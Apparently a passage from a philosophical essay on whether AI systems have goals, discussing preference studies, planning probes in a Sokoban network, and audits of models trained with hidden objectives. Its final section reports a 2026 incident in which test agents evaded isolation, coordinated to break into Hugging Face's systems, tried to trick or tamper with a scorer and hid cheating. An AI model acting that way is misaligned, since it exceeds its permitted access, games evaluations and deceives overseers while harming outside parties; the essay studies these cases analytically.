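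"Depends" is often a sensible answer. Most people would want to know more before ranking truthfulness above privacy, and that doesn't mean they lack values. Dennett thinks speech can make people's wants look more exact than they are, and forcing a model to answer A or B can have the same effect. The study supports both his position and Steiner's, since both allow that there may be no definite preference to find.

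Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the model's choices match its ranking, and it consistently made the match worse for the Claude models. A model can therefore be given a ranking and fail to follow it, much as an explicit goal can differ from an intrinsic desire. This result fits the internal view, which holds that a system can have a goal written down without really having that goal.

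Both halves of the comparison are still only things the model says. A person can likewise say he would return a lost wallet, first as a general principle and then in a detailed story, without ever having returned one. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Gu, Wang and Han, also counts a model's decisions in concrete scenarios as its revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that a model asked what to do about a runaway trolley is answering a hypothetical question, not making an actual choice. Their objection applies equally to the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*.

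### Plans inside a network

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban provides much more direct evidence about internal causes. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. A box pushed into the wrong corner may be stuck permanently, so good players have to think ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that had learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. Its designers had not built in a planner or a model of the game.

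Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained probes on the network's activity at each square of the grid. One set of probes predicted whether the player would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction.

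The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about its own future moves. Together, their predictions traced paths from boxes to targets, which the network extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, it began with an obvious route that a wall or box made impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving.

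To find out whether the plans affected its moves, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then altered its activity, adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random patterns. The table shows the percentage of successes in each of the network's three layers:

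| Layer | Player's route, learned pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, learned pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The learned patterns worked much better than the random ones on average, although the success of the random patterns varied greatly. The Sokoban network contains information about its future moves, and changing that information changes the moves in the expected way. Mazeika and colleagues' probes did not provide this kind of evidence.

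*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans its moves. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its activity and extends the path step by step. When a path reaches an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can develop.

These studies give the internal view its best support so far. The network searches, revises its plans and acts on them, although nobody programmed it to. But Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and evidence that a network stores a route doesn't show that it stores the reason for taking it. When the researchers changed the route, the network still got the boxes onto the targets, which suggests that its aim stayed the same, but they did not try to change the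 aim itself.

They also did not separate the targets from other things that might have accompanied them in training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the wall in CoinRun. Someone who holds a Goodhart-style account can accept the evidence of planning and still ask what the network is planning to reach. Dennett could also accept this evidence without changing his view, since he expects successful systems to have some internal organisation. For Smithies and Weiss, a network without feelings would want nothing, however well it planned.

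Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether networks in general learn to plan. A language model has far more possible actions than a Sokoban player, and researchers would need to know which plans to look for before they could train probes to find them.

### Looking for a goal that someone put there

Researchers who look for a model's goals usually have no independent way to check their answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a goal into a model and had teams look for it. This let them compare the teams' conclusions with the goal they had tried to instil.

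This gives an observer outside information about the goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann's problem normally rules out. But the CoinRun experiment showed that a model may not learn the goal someone tried to train into it. A team that reports something other than the intended goal may therefore be mistaken, or may have found what the training really produced.

A planted goal may also be unusually easy to find. In the title of a 2025 paper, Julian Minder and colleagues say that narrow fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples) "leaves clearly readable traces" in a model's internal activity. A goal that developed gradually throughout a model's training might leave no such traces. *AuditBench* (2026) continues this work by testing auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

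An exercise of this kind supports the internal view to the extent that a team finds a state that guides the model's behaviour in many situations. If a team succeeds only by questioning the model cleverly, the result supports Dennett's view just as well, because the team has found the description that best predicts what the model does. The team would not have learned in either case whether the goal appeals to the model.

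### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with an automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. Investigators had to judge the agents' motives from the records the agents left.

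METR (2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked rather than at stealing the answers. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how to trick the scorer or tamper with it. Some said they joined to get solutions to particular tasks, and others to get shared resources.

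The agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they kept coordinating after they had found the answers. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have had no reason to continue. Their written reasoning shows that they continued because they mistakenly believed the scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they thought having the right answer was not enough.

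This is close to how Dennett thinks people explain each other. The investigators ascribed to the agents a desire to get past the scorer and a false belief about how it worked, which together explain behaviour that would otherwise look pointless. Greenblatt traces the false belief to a paper the agents had read about the test. The case supports the intentional stance more than any other position, because to understand what had happened, the investigators needed an account of what the agents believed and wanted.

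The agents presumably wanted to understand the scorer for some further purpose, which is less clear. Most obviously, each agent may have wanted to pass its own task, but METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the others. These agents may have thought they had little to lose, since agents that had seen an answer by cheating believed it would disqualify them. They may instead have been pursuing a shared aim that nobody gave them.

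Someone who holds a Goodhart-style account would accept METR's conclusion for these agents on this test during July 7 to 13, the week the investigators examined. Concluding that the same agents want to deceive people would be much riskier, because Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to do so, even while they tried to hide evidence of cheating from the automatic scorer.

On the internal view, written reasoning is better evidence than actions alone, but the investigators still had to judge whether it guided what the agents did. They could not run the main model involved, so they could not test how it responded to different circumstances. They also relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, including one that had played a small part in the incident. A direct test would have been to convince some agents that the scorer accepted any correct answer, however obtained,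 and see whether they still turned to Hugging Face.
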